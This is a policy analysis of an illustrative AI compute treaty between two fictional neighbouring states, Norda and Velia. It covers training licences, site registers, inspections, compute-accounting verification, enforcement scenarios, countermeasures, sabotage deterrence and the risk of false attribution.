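**Article 1** forbids both states to do three things, and requires each to take reasonable steps to stop anyone else doing them on its territory. The forbidden acts are training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without a licence, counting chips in both countries together; knowingly holding, selling or running weights stolen from the other country; and using a model to break into the other country's computers or defraud its people. A list gives inspectors and judges clear rules to apply, but it goes out of date. Training a dangerous model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would not breach the article until the parties lowered the threshold. The article also binds both countries' intelligence services. One government may refuse to sign for that reason, but exempting spies would allow the thefts that worry Norda most.

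**Article 2** requires each state to register every computing site with more than 100 H100-equivalents, and data centres to report within 14 days any customer who rents that many. As in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the register must be complete within 120 days and updated every 90 days. Reaching 10^25 FLOP on 100 H100s would take about eight years, so the parties could set a higher limit, but they would then miss a customer who spreads a run over many small rentals. A leaked register would help thieves find the sites and, in a war, help an enemy bomb them. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

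**Article 3 (alerts and replies)** requires each government to keep an office open day and night. The office must acknowledge an ordinary complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. These deadlines come from Scher and colleagues' draft; the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Such deadlines are too slow for stolen weights, so the office must acknowledge an urgent alert within two hours. The sender has to name the suspected machine and supply evidence, such as a hash of the stolen file. Velia pays for night staff, and Norda may have to reveal how it found the machine.

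**Article 4** covers preserving evidence. Within 24 hours of an urgent alert, police record what the machine is running, copy its storage and disconnect it. They keep the copy for at least 60 days, and a judge reviews the order within three days. Asking the judge first would protect customers better but might give a thief several more days. Acting before the review could cut off an innocent company because of another state's mistake, so a state that sends a wrong alert pays compensation.

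**Article 5: joint inspection.** Each state may inspect up to six sites a year in the other, with access within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues use the same access time but allow 20 inspections. Local officials lead each visit, accompanied by inspectors whom both governments have approved in advance and an engineer from a third country. The hardest choice is whether to include military sites. Exempting them would give a complicit government somewhere to hide a project, but including them could let foreign engineers into an intelligence agency's server room, which few governments would accept. Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but most of the necessary devices do not exist yet.

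Article 6 sets out help for the weaker state, Velia. Norda pays for Velia's register, trains its investigators and lets its own testing institute examine suspect files. Velia's deadlines start when the staff and equipment are in place, or after 18 months at the latest. Without that limit, a reluctant government could delay by finding fault with every delivery. Norda's officers may advise in Velia but not arrest anyone. The arrangement has drawbacks for both states, since Velia could also use its new skills for domestic surveillance and becomes dependent on the state most likely to accuse it.

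**Article 7 (disputes)** gives a joint commission 30 days to settle a complaint. If it fails, a panel of three has 60 days to establish the facts by majority vote. Each state appoints one member, and the two states choose a chair from a third country when they sign the agreement. Neither state can veto a finding, whereas the parties could in the commissions on armed groups. Each government therefore accepts that its neighbour's appointee and the chair can together declare it in breach. Many training runs could finish within the 90 days this process may take, so any disconnection stays in force during that time.

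**Article 8** requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and its duties continue during that period. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Long notice stops a government from leaving just before it starts a forbidden project, but it also keeps an honest state bound to the agreement while its neighbour cheats. If the panel finds a serious breach, the victim may therefore suspend the agreement immediately. Scher and colleagues would also make a departing state hand over or disable its large clusters. Velia would be unlikely to sign that, since data centres are its main export.

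### Checking whether the neighbour complies

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three tasks: keeping known sites within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million might stay untraced even after further work. Satellite images reliably reveal only the largest sites, so Velia, which imports all its chips, would do better to start with its customs records.

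The table draws on two verification studies, one by Baker and colleagues and one by Scher and Thiergart, and on the readiness ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who bought the chips and where they should be | Trade and billing records are usable now; a full register needs some development |
| Site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now |
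| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | In early commercial use |
| Devices that monitor a site's network or power | Whether the declared work accounts for what the chips did | Years of development and testing still to come |
| Security features inside chips | What a chip ran and how much it computed | On sale for other purposes, but not yet secure enough against a state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What the staff know | Usable now, with uncertain reliability |

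The monitoring devices serve a method called compute accounting. The operator declares each job its chips performed. Inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on machines that both sides trust and compare the results, while the devices measure how busy the chips were in total. The inspectors then subtract the confirmed work and ask whether the remainder could hide a forbidden run:

**unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − confirmed chip-hours**

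A site with 32,000 H100s has about 69 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the site's work to rule one out, which is demanding but conceivable. A stolen model running on 16 chips uses about 35,000 chip-hours in that time, or 0.05 per cent of the total. Baker and colleagues expect power measurements to miss such small uses, because they fall within the margin of error. Features inside chips or devices on the network might eventually show that a model's weights had never left an approved group of chips, but only if the model's owner had put the weights on those chips.

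Most progress in 2026 has been in locating chips. Nvidia will require some specialised cloud firms outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for American audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, or roughly one in 200 of Epoch AI's total. The Chip Security Act calls for location tracking, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress has not yet passed the act.

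Velia might not welcome a tool that reports to Washington. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could give the United States secret access to its systems, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Norda and Velia could instead run their own location servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen would cost under $1 million over several years.

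The technology for checking what chips do is further from ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device, still only a schematic design, that would record traffic between a cluster and the outside world in a form both sides could trust. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a secure processor to add beside existing chips in under two years. Until then, they argue, physical access can often replace the missing technology.

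Interviews and whistleblowers may reveal plans as well as machines. Scher and colleagues would void secrecy contracts that prevent staff from reporting violations, and offer whistleblowers asylum. They acknowledge that paying informants could look like bribing citizens to betray their country. That objection is serious between neighbours with a tense border, so Velia might accept protection for staff who report to the joint commission but refuse to let Norda reward them.

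### The three cases under the agreement

Suppose the agreement is in force and both governments try to keep it.

| | (a) Training without a licence | (b) Running stolen weights | (c) Misusing open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A firm rents 3,200 H100s from four Velian data centres and starts a 90-day run | A thief copies a Nordan company's model to two servers in Velia | A gang in Velia uses an open model to black out a Nordan town |
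| First sign | Day 14: the rental reports add up to 3,200 chips, and there is no licence | Day 10: the company discovers the theft | Day 0: the power fails |
| Alert | Velia informs Norda on day 15 | Norda sends an urgent alert on day 10 | Norda traces a rented server and sends an alert on day 2 |
| Action | Inspectors visit on day 20, and Velia disconnects the chips on day 21 | Police copy and disconnect the servers on day 11 | Police disconnect the server on day 3 and arrest two people on day 10 |
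| Where it fails | At the licence, if Velia grants one to anybody who pays | Before the alert, if the thief has made another copy | Before the attack, and again if the gang is in the border province |

The agreement works best in case (a), where Velia stops the run before a quarter of it is done. Its weak point is that it relies on Velia being willing to turn down a good customer. The parties could write minimum conditions for a licence into Article 1, but Norda would then be helping to decide which businesses Velia may host.

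In case (b), Velia meets every deadline but may still fail to contain the model, because a file of that size can leave the country in hours and nobody knew of the theft for ten days. The police can stop one copy and perhaps learn where others went. In case (c), the agreement helps Norda catch the gang but did not prevent the blackout. If the gang lives in the province that Velia does not control, even a sincere government cannot send police there within 24 hours.

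### If the neighbour will not or cannot act

Norda should start with consultation and, if Velia lacks skills or equipment, offer aid. If Velia is unwilling, Norda can take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion. It needs no proof of a breach to expel diplomats, stop voluntary aid or impose sanctions that break no treaty. Kurosaki notes that the United States has used sanctions and criminal charges against state-linked hackers for a decade, but that these measures punish hackers afterwards and do not protect the hackers' targets.

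Countermeasures go further, because they are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty on landing rights for airlines. The 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, written by the UN's International Law Commission, allow them only in response to another state's breach. The victim must first ask the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps before then to protect its rights. The measures must be proportionate, as reversible as possible and aimed at compliance, and must stop once the other state complies. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

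Countermeasures require a breach, which is a serious obstacle in case (b). As Kurosaki explains, a state that does not regard copying weights as unlawful has no basis for countermeasures when its own weights are copied. Article 1 of the illustrative agreement would remove this obstacle between the two parties by making the theft a breach, whatever their views on sovereignty in cyberspace. Norda may benefit more from this than from the inspections.

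If Velia does everything it reasonably can but is still unable to stop the harm, it breaches no obligation, so Norda may not take countermeasures against it. Norda could plead necessity, a narrow defence for a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. This might justify remotely disabling a server during an attack on Norda's hospitals. Japan has authorised "remote access and neutralization measures" of this kind, though other governments may dispute their legality. Necessity would probably not justify action against a stolen file that nobody has used yet.

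Norda can also go to the UN Security Council. The council can recommend a settlement or, if it finds a threat to international peace, impose binding sanctions or authorise force. Any of the five permanent members can block binding measures, so Velia would be fairly safe if one of them were a close ally. The council is also unlikely to treat ordinary fraud or the theft of a company's file as a threat to peace.

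### Force against an "unwilling or unable" host

Some governments claim a right to use force without the council's approval if a neighbour is "unwilling or unable" to stop an armed group from attacking them. The United States made this argument in September 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Turkey and Israel have made similar claims. Supporters say that a state's right to defend itself under the UN Charter would mean little if attackers could escape by crossing a border. The American scholar Ashley Deeks argued in 2012 that the attacked state should first seek the host's consent, ask it to deal with the threat and give it time to respond.

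Critics answer that the test has no basis in the Charter's text and lets the stronger state judge the weaker. The Belgian scholar Olivier Corten argued in 2016 that states as a whole had not accepted it. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, opposes any rewriting of the right to self-defence. In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim that rebel attacks justified its military operations in Congo, because the court did not find Congo responsible for the attacks. But the court left open whether a large attack by an independent group could justify self-defence.

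Even if the test is good law, it requires an armed attack. Unlicensed training, theft of weights and fraud do not qualify, but a cyberattack that killed many people might. Norda would still have to show that force was necessary, which is difficult when the gang can run the same open model somewhere else the next day. An attack on the people directing the operation would be easier to justify than one on a data centre that also serves a hospital.

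### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. If one country tried to gain lasting dominance through a far more powerful AI, its rivals would disrupt the project through spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think great powers would already behave this way. To make this form of deterrence more stable, they suggest that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities and consider inspections.

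The idea has some force, because states have sabotaged dangerous projects before, including Iran's uranium enrichment, and a government that expects sabotage has a reason to prefer negotiated limits. But a step towards dominance through AI is much harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Three analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned in 2025 whether such a vague trigger could support stable deterrence and whether sabotage would reliably work. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold also objected that year that rivals may overlook a breakthrough, or attack because they wrongly believe one has happened.

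If a foreign company trained a huge model in Velia, the bombs would fall on Velia, although the company and its government might be a continent away. As the host state, Velia therefore has a strong incentive to license large training runs and show its neighbours what they are for. The threat of bombing doesn't help against a stolen copy on two servers, because nobody would know where the servers were.

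### Acting on a false accusation

Evidence about digital acts often points to the wrong culprit. In February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers, but in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Even when investigators identify the right machine, they may not know whether to blame the customer, the data centre or the government. In their 2015 report on norms, UN experts warned that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to hold that country responsible.

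Monitoring also produces false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites programs that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to deceive them. Suppose Norda and Velia use a test that is right 95 per cent of the time on 200 sites, two of which hide forbidden training. The test should find about 1.9 of the guilty sites and wrongly flag about 9.9 of the others:

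**chance that a flagged site is guilty = 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 9.9) ≈ 16 per cent**

If a second, equally accurate test also flags the site, and its errors are unrelated to the first's, the chance rises to about 78 per cent. This is a good reason to combine a device with a different kind of check, such as an interview, because two devices that rely on the same data might make the same mistakes.

When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification, then investigating the particular site, applying more intrusive checks, pausing the chips and, finally, imposing partial penalties. They also suggest using reporting duties to help settle who is to blame. A data centre that promptly reports a suspicious customer is less likely to be an accomplice than one that stays silent, and the same is true of a government.

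If a state takes countermeasures and its accusation is wrong, it has itself broken the law and owes compensation. It can restore landing rights or reconnect a data centre within days and pay for the loss, but it cannot undo an air strike. It therefore needs much stronger evidence before using force than before asking Velia to pause a suspicious site. Evidence about a few rented machines will rarely be strong enough to justify force.
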